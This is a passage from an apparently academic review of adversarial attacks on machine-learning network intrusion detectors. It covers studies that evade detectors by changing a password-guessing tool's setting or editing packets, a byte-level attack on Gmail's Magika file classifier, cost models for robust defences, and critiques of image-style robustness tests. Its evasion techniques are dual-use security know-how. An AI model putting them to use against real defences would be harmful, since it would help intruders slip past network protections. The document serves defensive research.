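Duplicates also make testing too easy. If a researcher splits the flows at random, copies of the same flow can end up in both the training and the test data, and the detector only has to recognise flows it was trained on. Letting information from the test data leak into training is called data snooping. Zaro notes that Arp and colleagues included data snooping and comparisons against unsuitable baselines in their 2022 catalogue of mistakes that inflate results in security research.

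Removing exact duplicates only partly solves the problem, because flows from one attack session can be nearly identical. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones from the same staged week, the convolutional network's detection rate for unaltered attacks fell from 99.9 to 96.2 percent. The random forest still caught 99.5 percent, but the false-positive rate of both models rose from about 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

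### What an attack on a shortcut proves

A model may separate attacks from harmless traffic using a shortcut, a feature that has nothing to do with the harm. If all the attacks in a dataset come from one machine, for instance, a model can learn that machine's address and score almost perfectly. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps for this kind of reason, but subtler shortcuts can remain in packet sizes and timing. Sheatsley and colleagues may have encountered one when their attack hid nearly every malicious record by switching its service to IRC, which in NSL-KDD is a strong sign of a benign record.

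An attack that exploits a shortcut shows that the model relied on it, which is worth knowing before installing the model. It doesn't show that a detector trained on other traffic has the same weakness, because the weakness comes from how the training data was staged. An operator whose users never use IRC, for example, would probably not end up with a detector that treats IRC traffic as benign.

Shortcuts can also make a detector look safer than it is. If a model recognises floods by a quirk in the test server's replies, an attack that is not allowed to alter those replies will fail, and the experimenter will report that the detector is robust. This may partly explain why Zaro's tree-based detectors withstood altered attacks but missed many unfamiliar ones. A very high or very low evasion rate can therefore reflect the dataset more than the method of attack.

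### Altered packets on a changing network

Staged datasets cover a few days, whereas a detector may run for years. In that time people install new programs and add or remove machines, and a model trained on older traffic becomes less accurate, which is called concept drift. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, examined attacks that try to evade a detector already weakened by drift.

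Their "blind" attacker has no access to the detector and does not know that the detector has deteriorated, so it disguises its traffic without knowing whether it needs to. Earlier studies of attackers' knowledge had considered a similar kind of intruder the most realistic.

Apruzzese and colleagues used public packet recordings from a real organisation with more than 300 machines. The recordings span several years and contain both harmless and malicious traffic. The researchers altered the malicious packets directly, then compared how well detectors recognised the altered and original versions. One case study covered 8 days and the other 4 years, and together they used 48 detectors.

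The alterations lowered the detection rate when the network had drifted, but in some cases they worked against the attacker. A blind change can move a sample either way across a model's decision boundary. Suppose an outdated detector catches 60 of 100 attacks, and a change to the packets hides 20 of those but exposes 10 of the 40 it was missing. The detection rate falls to 50 percent, which would appear in a table of results as a successful evasion. But an intruder whose attack was among the 10 exposed would have done better to leave the packets unaltered, and could not have known this in advance.

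An image attacker with full access to the model can avoid this problem by checking whether an input already fools the model and, if so, leaving it unchanged. In the retraining experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy, the attacker was also wrong about the detector. However, only Apruzzese and colleagues altered packets, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and the question as still open.

Changing recorded packets also has a limitation that Verkerken and colleagues discuss at length. An intruder controls a machine but not the recording, which a router or similar device makes after the packets have left. Adding an exact number of bytes to one particular packet may be infeasible, especially if the connection is encrypted. Larger packets also take up more bandwidth, which can change when other packets arrive and whether some are lost and sent again. An experimenter who edits the recording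 and extracts the features from the edited file will miss all of these problems.

Verkerken and colleagues concede that an attacker with the necessary privileges on the machine can edit a recording and then send the packets from it. They ask researchers to do the same and test the detector on what the router captures. The difference this makes probably depends on the detector. A few milliseconds of extra delay may not affect a model that relies on totals, but may well affect Kitsune, which is very sensitive to timing.

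### Running the attack differently

Verkerken and colleagues think most intruders would try something simpler than editing packets, such as running a slightly different command on their own machine. They call this a host-space perturbation, meaning any other way of reaching the same goal from the same machines with the same privileges. Slowing down a port scan is one example. The definition does not limit how much the traffic changes or require the change to evade the detector.

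They found no earlier study that clearly tested this. The closest was an experiment in which Catillo's group used the attacking machine's network settings to delay packets. But this method requires administrator rights on the machine, and it also delays harmless traffic to the same target.

For their main test, Verkerken and colleagues chose a common tool that guesses SSH passwords. Depending on one setting, the tool either keeps guessing over a single connection until the server closes it, by default after six failures, or opens a new connection for every guess. The password guesses in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 all used the first method. An attacker can switch to the second by changing one character of the command, without extra privileges.

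They trained five kinds of detector on corrected versions of the two datasets. All five caught more than 99 percent of the original password attack and raised almost no false alarms. The datasets contain no examples of the other setting, so they generated some with a network simulator that they configured to resemble the original test networks.

They then repeated the experiment in a real home with more than 35 active devices, including laptops, game consoles and light bulbs. They recorded 12 hours of normal traffic and ran the password tool from one computer against another. They trained each detector on flows with several guesses per connection, and the table shows the percentage of flows with one guess per connection that it then caught.

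| Detector | CIC-IDS2017, trained on the password attack only | CIC-IDS2017, trained on all attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Home network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 49.0 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 98.6 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | below 0.1 | 0 | 49.0 |
| Neural network | 0 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Most detectors missed nearly all of the new attack flows, which were produced without gradients, a surrogate model or queries to the detectors. Training on more kinds of attack did not help. The boosted trees detected almost all of the new flows after training on only one kind of attack, but almost none after training on every attack in the dataset.

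The simulator could have caused part of this, since its traffic might differ from the original recordings for reasons unrelated to the setting. But when Verkerken and colleagues simulated the original setting under 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication, nine of the ten detectors still caught between 73 and 99 percent of the flows. The simulator alone therefore cannot explain why most of them failed on the new setting. The exception was the random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which caught none of the simulated flows even with the original setting, so its zero in the table may be unrelated to the changed command.

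Results from the home network, which needed no simulator, were much the same. But switching from one guess per connection to several worked less well for the attacker than the reverse. When the detectors had trained on one guess per connection and the attacker used several, the three tree-based detectors missed every attack, while the support vector machine and the neural network caught them all. An intruder who doesn't know what the detector trained on can't tell which setting is safer.

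Flows from the same tool with the same setting also look so alike that they form a single cluster, and a detector tends to catch nearly all of them or none. The results are therefore closer to a handful of observations than to thousands. Results for other password-guessing tools were mixed. Against one tool, the support vector machines and neural networks still caught at least 89 percent of the flows, while the tree-based detectors caught at most about 2 percent.

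These detectors were also narrow, because they had learned password guessing from one tool with one setting. An operator could add the other setting to the training data and might then catch both. The experiment is strong evidence that near-perfect scores on these datasets don't show that a detector can recognise password guessing in general. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, whose makers can train on many tools and networks. The experiment resembles Zaro's test with unseen kinds of attack, except that these detectors had been trained on password guessing and still missed it when the setting changed.

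### Editing the table instead

Verkerken and colleagues also checked whether they could have obtained the same results without running the tool. In the home network, the differences between six guesses per connection and one were much less regular than the sixfold increase in packets one might expect. The total time between forward packets differed by a factor of more than four, while other timing features differed by about a half or by nearly double. The researchers are inconsistent about which setting produced the longer flows, though a connection with six guesses should normally last longer than one with a single guess.

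They took real flows from one setting and multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six to imitate the other. They also updated every dependent feature so that the records obeyed the rules of network traffic. They then ran the records through detectors trained on real traffic from the setting being imitated. These detectors caught the real flows every time, so they should have caught a faithful imitation every time too.

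The support vector machine and the neural network caught the imitations, but the decision tree, the random forest and the boosted trees caught none of them. An experimenter who relied on the edited table would have reported that the attack completely evaded three of the five detectors, when all five would have caught the real traffic. The result was badly wrong even though the records were valid and the changes came from a reasonable understanding of how the tool works. This is only one case, with a deliberately simple approximation, but few studies that edit feature tables also run the real attack, which they would need to do to notice such an error.

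### A detector in operation

Researchers trained all of these detectors for experiments. An organisation's actual defences have several layers, and fooling one model may not be enough to get past them. Verkerken and colleagues note that security teams increasingly use machine learning, so there are systems to test, but an outsider can't test them without the owner's help.

The nearest comparison is a test of the system that checks Gmail attachments, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). The work involved Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission. Gmail first compares a file with known malware. Then a neural network called Magika, together with simpler tools, identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type, because running every advanced scanner on every file would take too much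 computing power.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. They adapted a gradient-based method from research on language models to change individual bytes of a file. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify a file in 90 percent of cases. That figure covers only Magika's errors, but they also showed as a proof of concept that altered malware could pass through Gmail undetected.

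They then developed a defence that relies on keeping a small part of the system secret. Against the defended model, even an attacker with large resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google deployed the defence.

This is much stronger evidence than an edited table, because the altered files were real, the malware went through the system that protects users, and the engineers who ran that system confirmed the outcome. It also shows that a gradient-based attack can be practical in security. But nearly everything about the setting favoured the attacker. Whoever writes a file can choose its bytes, and Magika takes those bytes directly as input, so the attacker has no feature extraction to reverse. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, which gave the attacker exact gradients. Anyone can also open a Gmail account and check whether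 a file arrives.

A network intruder usually has none of these advantages, so the 90 percent rate is very weak evidence of how often an intrusion detector would fail. It may be more relevant that the weak point was a component that only decided where to send the file. Intrusion detectors can have similar components, such as one that decides which traffic a model examines, and tests that feed records straight to a classifier leave them out.

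Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is unrelated to whether a file is dangerous. They use the count only to compare defences and to show how fragile a model is. Perturbation budgets from image research could be used the same way for flow records, as long as nobody reads them as limits on what a real attacker can do.

### Whether real attackers do this

Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real adversaries used gradient-based attacks to cause harm through a production system, despite more than ten years of research. They write that the usual explanation is that such an attack is rarely the easiest way to achieve an attacker's goal. For example, someone who wants to fool an image classifier can try random pictures until one works, or change the brightness.

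Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed published attacks to judge which ones an average organisation should worry about, and they also found limited evidence of real use. They mention a survey of attacks on recommender systems and another of attacks on training data, neither of which documented a case outside research. They do describe the well-known case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations. Twitter users did real damage by teaching it to produce racist messages, and they needed no algorithm to do so.

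There is even less evidence on intrusion detectors. The case studies by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues covered phishing and other fields, but not network intrusion.

A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that there are none, because a successful evasion produces no alert. If an organisation discovered the intrusion later, for example when stolen data turned up for sale, investigators would have to find out whether a model had examined the traffic and why it raised no alert. Even with a full recording of the traffic, they would probably see only a slow scan or an unusual pattern of connections. An intruder who chose that pattern to fool a model would leave much the same traces as one who was being careful or using a tool's default settings.

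Better evidence that intruders are not using adversarial examples would have to come from intrusions that somebody discovered without using the model. If an operator had kept the packets, analysts could run them through the detector as it was at the time, count the attacks it missed, and look for signs that the intruder had tested or copied the model. The intruder's own tools would be even more informative. Without such studies, the argument that adversarial attacks are rare is plausible, but it rests mainly on their difficulty and the easier options intruders have, not on measurements of how often they happen.

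The frequency matters because defences have a price. Raff and colleagues estimate it with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary detector, p the share of all its inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy that the operator gives up by switching to a more robust one. They assume that every adversarial input fools the ordinary detector, while the robust one makes only its usual share of mistakes. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two detectors are equally good when

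z = A · p

If an ordinary detector is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are adversarial, a robust detector is worth having if its accuracy is at least 94.05 percent. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, especially since training one can take over 100 times as much computing as training an ordinary model.

Networks have far fewer malicious inputs than that. If 100 of a million flows a day are malicious and every one of them is adversarial, p is 0.0001, and the operator should give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. But equal costs are a poor assumption for intrusion detection, and Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. With cₐ for the cost of an adversarial error and cₙ for that of an ordinary one, their model gives

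z = A · p · cₐ / ((1 − p) · cₙ + p · cₐ)

If an adversarial error does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.6 percentage points, but it drops back to about 0.1 points if only one of the 100 malicious flows is adversarial. An operator can reasonably guess how harmful each kind of error is, but nobody has measured how many intruders try to fool the model.

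## Why image-style tests are still used, and what their scores mean

To decide whether a robust detector is worth its drawbacks, an operator needs to know how robust it is. In 2026 many researchers still measured robustness by running attacks designed for images on rows of scaled features. These tests are quick and easy to repeat. Researchers who use them also argue that a detector that withstands an attacker who can change any feature value should withstand a weaker one, but whether this is true depends on which changes the test covers.

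### Three experiments from 2026

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (June 2026), Raj, Bastian and colleagues asked which kind of model holds up best under attack. They used about 1.2 million flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of internet-connected devices, and trained three models to sort them into 12 classes. The models were a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), and what they call a convolutional network, although it consists of six ordinary, fully connected layers.

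They expressed each feature in standard deviations from its mean, then applied FGSM and PGD with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. A random forest has no gradients, so they tested it on the records made to fool the "convolutional" network. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attack and budget | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.98 |
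| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Raj and colleagues concluded that high accuracy on ordinary data can be misleading, and recommended convolutional networks for working detectors. But accuracy over 12 classes is a poor measure of evasion, because mistaking a port scan for a flood counts as an error even though the operator would still get an alert. The forest's accuracy of 26.8 percent is also close to the share of benign flows in the test set, 26.9 percent. The forest may therefore have labelled nearly every altered flow benign, which would be much worse for an operator than confusing one attack with another.

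A month earlier, elShehaby and Matrawy had published a study of whether a neural network's design can make it robust without added defences. They ran about 2,200 experiments with FGSM, BIM and PGD on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. Networks with more layers were easier to fool on average, and so were networks with more features once the number passed 30. But networks with only 12 features were easier to fool at some attack budgets than those with 30, and they also did slightly worse on ordinary traffic.

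The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Even with a budget of 0.5, the attacks changed fewer than 30 percent of its correct predictions. They changed more than half of the correct predictions of networks with four or five layers that used all 123 features, even though those networks had trained on adversarial examples. This comparison varies depth, features and training at once, so it can't show whether the same training would have helped the small network.

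Fewer features help partly because the test sets a limit on how much an attack can change each feature, so the attack can do more when there are more features, as Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out for images. Which features remain matters more to an intruder than how many. elShehaby and Matrawy ranked features by how well they separated the classes, but a feature that separates them well can still be easy for an intruder to change.

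In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026), Alatawi tested eight attacks on fifteen models, using 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several older datasets into one format. Alatawi made all the adversarial examples for one neural network, then also tried them on the other fourteen models. Alatawi altered only malicious records and counted an attack as successful only if the record passed as benign, so this test is closer to evasion than the other two.

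PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82 and 88 percent across the models. Letting several models vote did not help against the strongest attacks, and PGD still succeeded 98 percent of the time. Alatawi gives the average success rate for all attacks on undefended models as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the detailed results. The higher figure fits the reported fall in detection better. A defence that involved training on adversarial examples cut the average to 0.03.

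### The case for testing this way

Much of the appeal of image-style tests is that they take less time and work. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. PGD took 0.12 seconds to alter a record of botnet traffic, while an attack that kept related features consistent took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that changed the actual program and ran it to check that it still worked took 45 seconds. Someone who alters packets also has to build a test network and check whether the attack still reaches its target, which few groups could do for 2,200 configurations.

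The tests are also easy to repeat, because free libraries supply the attacks and the datasets are public. Within one study, researchers can compare models fairly by testing them all on the same altered records. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable, because the same budget can mean different things.

| Study | Scale on which the attack makes its changes | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
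| Raj and colleagues | Standard deviations | Any wrong class out of 12 |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Standard deviations | Any correct prediction that becomes wrong |
| Alatawi | Each feature's range, from 0 to 1 | A malicious record that passes as benign |
| Zaro | Standard deviations of logarithms | A malicious record that passes as benign |

The strongest argument for these tests is that they are harder than real attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy call their assumptions "intentionally generous to the attacker", who has the model's gradients and can edit its inputs. They accept that real intruders have neither advantage, but argue that a detector that holds up under these conditions will be at least as useful in practice. Raj and colleagues likewise write that a model that withstands an attacker with full access will necessarily resist one with less.

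Engineers in other fields use the same reasoning when they test a bridge with far more weight than its traffic will put on it. This reasoning also justifies using a detector's gradients in tests even if no intruder can access them. A tester uses the gradients to look for the detector's mistakes as efficiently as possible, and an intruder might find the same mistakes by luck.

### What the worst-case argument requires

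Let x be the record of an attack, R(x) all the records that an intruder could produce by sending the attack differently, and B(x) all the records within the test's budget. If B(x) contains everything in R(x), then

max J(θ, x′, y) over x′ in R(x) ≤ max J(θ, x′, y) over x′ in B(x)

where J is again the loss. The left side is the worst that an intruder could do and the right side is the worst that the test allows. A detector that is right about every record in B(x) is then safe from every record in R(x), including those that an intruder finds without gradients.

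An attacker who knows less about the model is weaker in this sense, but one limited to real traffic is not, because that limit rules out some changes the test allows and permits others the test leaves out. In the login attempt from the first section, the client sends 12 packets in two seconds. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 seconds for duration and 50 for forward packets. A budget of 0.1 then allows durations from 0 to 4 seconds and packet counts from 7 to 17. This range includes impossible records, such as those with 12.5 packets or with a packet rate that doesn't match their packet count. It leaves out the same login attempt spread over eight seconds, which an intruder can produce by waiting.

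Changes of that size are common in the experiments with real packets. In Han and colleagues' experiments, for example, the altered password-guessing attack took four times as long as the original. The altered traffic does not have to look like the original to a person, and even for images, Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic case that required an imperceptible change.

A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. Including the eight-second login would require a budget of 0.3, which would also let the packet count fall to −3. As the region grows, it includes more impossible records that may fool the model, until almost every detector fails. All three models that Raj and colleagues tested had accuracy below 30 percent under PGD with a budget of 0.1. Even if that region had included everything an intruder could do, accuracy that low would guarantee very little.

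The test must also find the worst record in the region. FGSM and PGD only approximate it, and they can fail when the gradient gives little guidance. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to this failure. ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs, which hides directions the attack would otherwise follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the model's mistakes harder to find but doesn't remove them. Other kinds of search may still find them. Zaro's, which doesn't use gradients, did more damage than PGD. The small network may be less robust than it looked, since elShehaby and Matrawy tried only attacks that follow gradients.

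Even a valid worst-case score is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show which detector would do better against real traffic. A detector that catches 60 percent of attacks in the worst case might catch 95 percent when intruders are limited to changes they can actually make, while one that catches 80 percent in the worst case might still catch only 80. The recommendation to prefer convolutional networks therefore wouldn't follow from Raj and colleagues' scores, even if their test had covered every real change.

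### Scores that are too low or too high

Thresholds alone don't make a random forest fragile. Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's collapse to its thresholds, since a tiny change to a feature can cross one and flip the result. But Zaro attacked a random forest with a search designed to exploit this weakness. For each feature, the search tried values just above and just below the thresholds within reach, up to 24 of them. With a budget of 0.5, the forest still caught 99.3 percent of the attacks.

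Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Zaro had removed timestamps and addresses, and let the attack change only features that an intruder might influence. Raj and colleagues list the time of the flow and its identification number among the features. In a dataset of staged attacks, a forest can learn when each attack took place, so a small shift in time might be enough to make it misclassify a flow. Such a forest would probably also do badly on the next day's traffic, even if no attacker had altered it.

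The results on the altered records also suggest that the forest was unusually sensitive. At the smallest budget, the "convolutional" network that the records were made to fool still classified 95.5 percent of them correctly, but the forest got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. In a separate test, Raj and colleagues added random noise to imitate a changing network, and they judged the forest unsuitable there too. The forest may have failed on almost any change, including many that no traffic could cause.

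They describe the attack inconsistently. In describing the method, they say an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size by adjusting the timing, size or number of packets. In discussing its limits, they write that all FGSM and PGD attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". If the second statement is right, the forest's 26.8 percent does not show what an intruder could achieve.

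Scores can also be too high. A detector that withstands every small change may still miss an attack that someone runs more slowly or with a different setting. Zaro's detectors caught far fewer attacks from unseen families than altered versions of known attacks. An operator who reads a robustness score as the share of attacks the detector will catch could be wrong in either direction, and can't tell which from the score alone.

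### Training on unrealistic examples

Even if the tests are poor estimates of risk, their altered records might still be useful for training. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low under the strongest attack within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over the training data and δ is the change to the input. The inner part is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training on the result. The program has to repeat the attack as the model changes, which takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as normal training, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. A version that needs less computing makes the altered records once, adds them to the data and retrains the model.

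Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, apply this formula to UNSW-NB15. They measure how far an attack shifts the output of each layer of the network, and concentrate the training on the layers whose output shifts most. They write that limiting the change to each feature keeps the traffic valid in meaning. This assumption comes from image research, and Merzouk and colleagues' audit had already shown that it fails for flow records.

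Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, were more careful and allowed changes only to features that they considered changeable. Their defence combines several classifiers, trained partly on altered records, with an autoencoder that checks anything the classifiers label benign. It caught 87.55 percent of the attacks altered by a generative network on NSL-KDD and 91.24 percent on UNSW-NB15. But on unaltered UNSW-NB15 records, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 73.6 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for an undefended k-nearest-neighbours detector. If altered attacks are rare, the defence could make detection worse overall.

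Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model from realistic ones. For botnet traffic, they generated the unrealistic examples with PGD and the realistic ones with FENCE, which changes one feature of a record and then updates the features that depend on it. Every FENCE record satisfied the known constraints, and none of the PGD records did. The detectors were neural networks trained on recordings of three botnets. Before the extra training, they recognised 0, 71 and 85 percent of the botnet records that FENCE had altered. Training on PGD examples raised all three figures to 100 percent, the same as training on FENCE examples, and hardly changed performance on ordinary traffic.

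Both attacks exploited the same weakness. They made their largest changes to one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and pushed the records in nearly the same direction. Training against one therefore removed the weakness that the other used. This is good evidence that an impossible record can expose a real fault in a model. However, FENCE also edits records rather than traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that its records can always be turned back into raw data, but they sent no altered traffic, and they knew of no attack on botnet detectors that changed the traffic itself.

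The results for text were weaker. The unrealistic attack misspelled words, and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. On a set of film reviews, a classifier without extra training got 5.5 percent of the realistically altered sentences right. Training on misspellings raised this to 9.3 percent, and training on synonyms raised it to 17.7 percent. Even four times as much training on misspellings did not match the result of training on synonyms.

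For malware, training on the unrealistic examples barely helped. The realistic attack altered Windows programs and ran them in isolation to check that they still worked. The detector, a random forest, recognised 76.25 percent of these programs before any extra training and 76.83 percent after training on PGD examples. Training on the altered programs raised the figure to 95.24 percent. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the detector on examples from a feature-vector attack that obeyed known constraints, but this didn't help either. Unlike in the botnet case, the attacks on feature vectors moved the samples in quite different directions from the real alterations, and much less far.

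An intruder who alters packets may be more like the malware author than like FENCE, because the changes start in the real object and have side effects on many features. Network studies by Han's group and Catillo's group support this comparison, since both found that training on altered feature vectors did little against altered traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that engineers try the easily generated examples first, because if a small number doesn't help, adding more won't either. Engineers still need some realistic attacks to test whether the training has helped.

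Alatawi's defence had no such test. It added "adversarial" as a third label beside "normal" and "attack", and trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell the three apart. The training and test data contained examples from the same eight attacks. Seven of the attacks failed completely against this defence, and the eighth, ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, succeeded 27 percent of the time. A second classifier identified which attack had produced a record. It was 97 percent accurate overall and almost never wrong about FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or ZOO.

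The altered records evidently carried marks of their origin. Some of these may be faults that real packets can't produce, such as fractions in columns that should hold whole numbers. A detector that learns to recognise such marks will do extremely well in this test, but an intruder who sends real packets won't leave them. The fall in the success rate to 0.03 is therefore very weak evidence of protection on a network. Alatawi describes the evaluation as a test of feature-level robustness and leaves attacks the classifier has not seen to future work.

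### Comparing an attack with random noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues used the same kind of test but drew a narrower conclusion. They tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two models that have already learned from many other tables. A user gives such a model some labelled rows along with the new ones, and it classifies the new rows without further training. They compared both models with XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from internet-connected devices.

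They first removed features that could separate attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly on their own, seven from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT. This lowers the risk that an attack merely exploits a shortcut. They then trained a surrogate on each model's output probabilities and ran a version of PGD against the surrogate, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations. The attack could change every remaining feature, and no rule kept the features consistent with one another.

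They also tested each model on inputs changed at random within the same budget, which most earlier studies had not done. If random changes fool a model as often as the attack does, the model is fragile and the gradient has contributed nothing. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL beat random noise by 35.1 percentage points at the smallest budget but by only 0.6 points at the largest. Without this comparison, the attack would have seemed responsible for the high success rate at the largest budget.

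In most other settings, the attack did clearly better than noise. Its largest advantage was 38.5 points on CIC-IDS2017, against XGBoost, and 54.3 points on N-BaIoT, against TabPFN-2.5. The newer models and the conventional one were therefore both vulnerable. The success rates include benign rows that the attack made look malicious, so they aren't strictly evasion rates.

Nassiri and colleagues warn that the largest perturbation budgets may be unrealistic for some network features. They describe the result as a weakness of the models in feature space and say it does not show that valid network traffic could produce every altered record.
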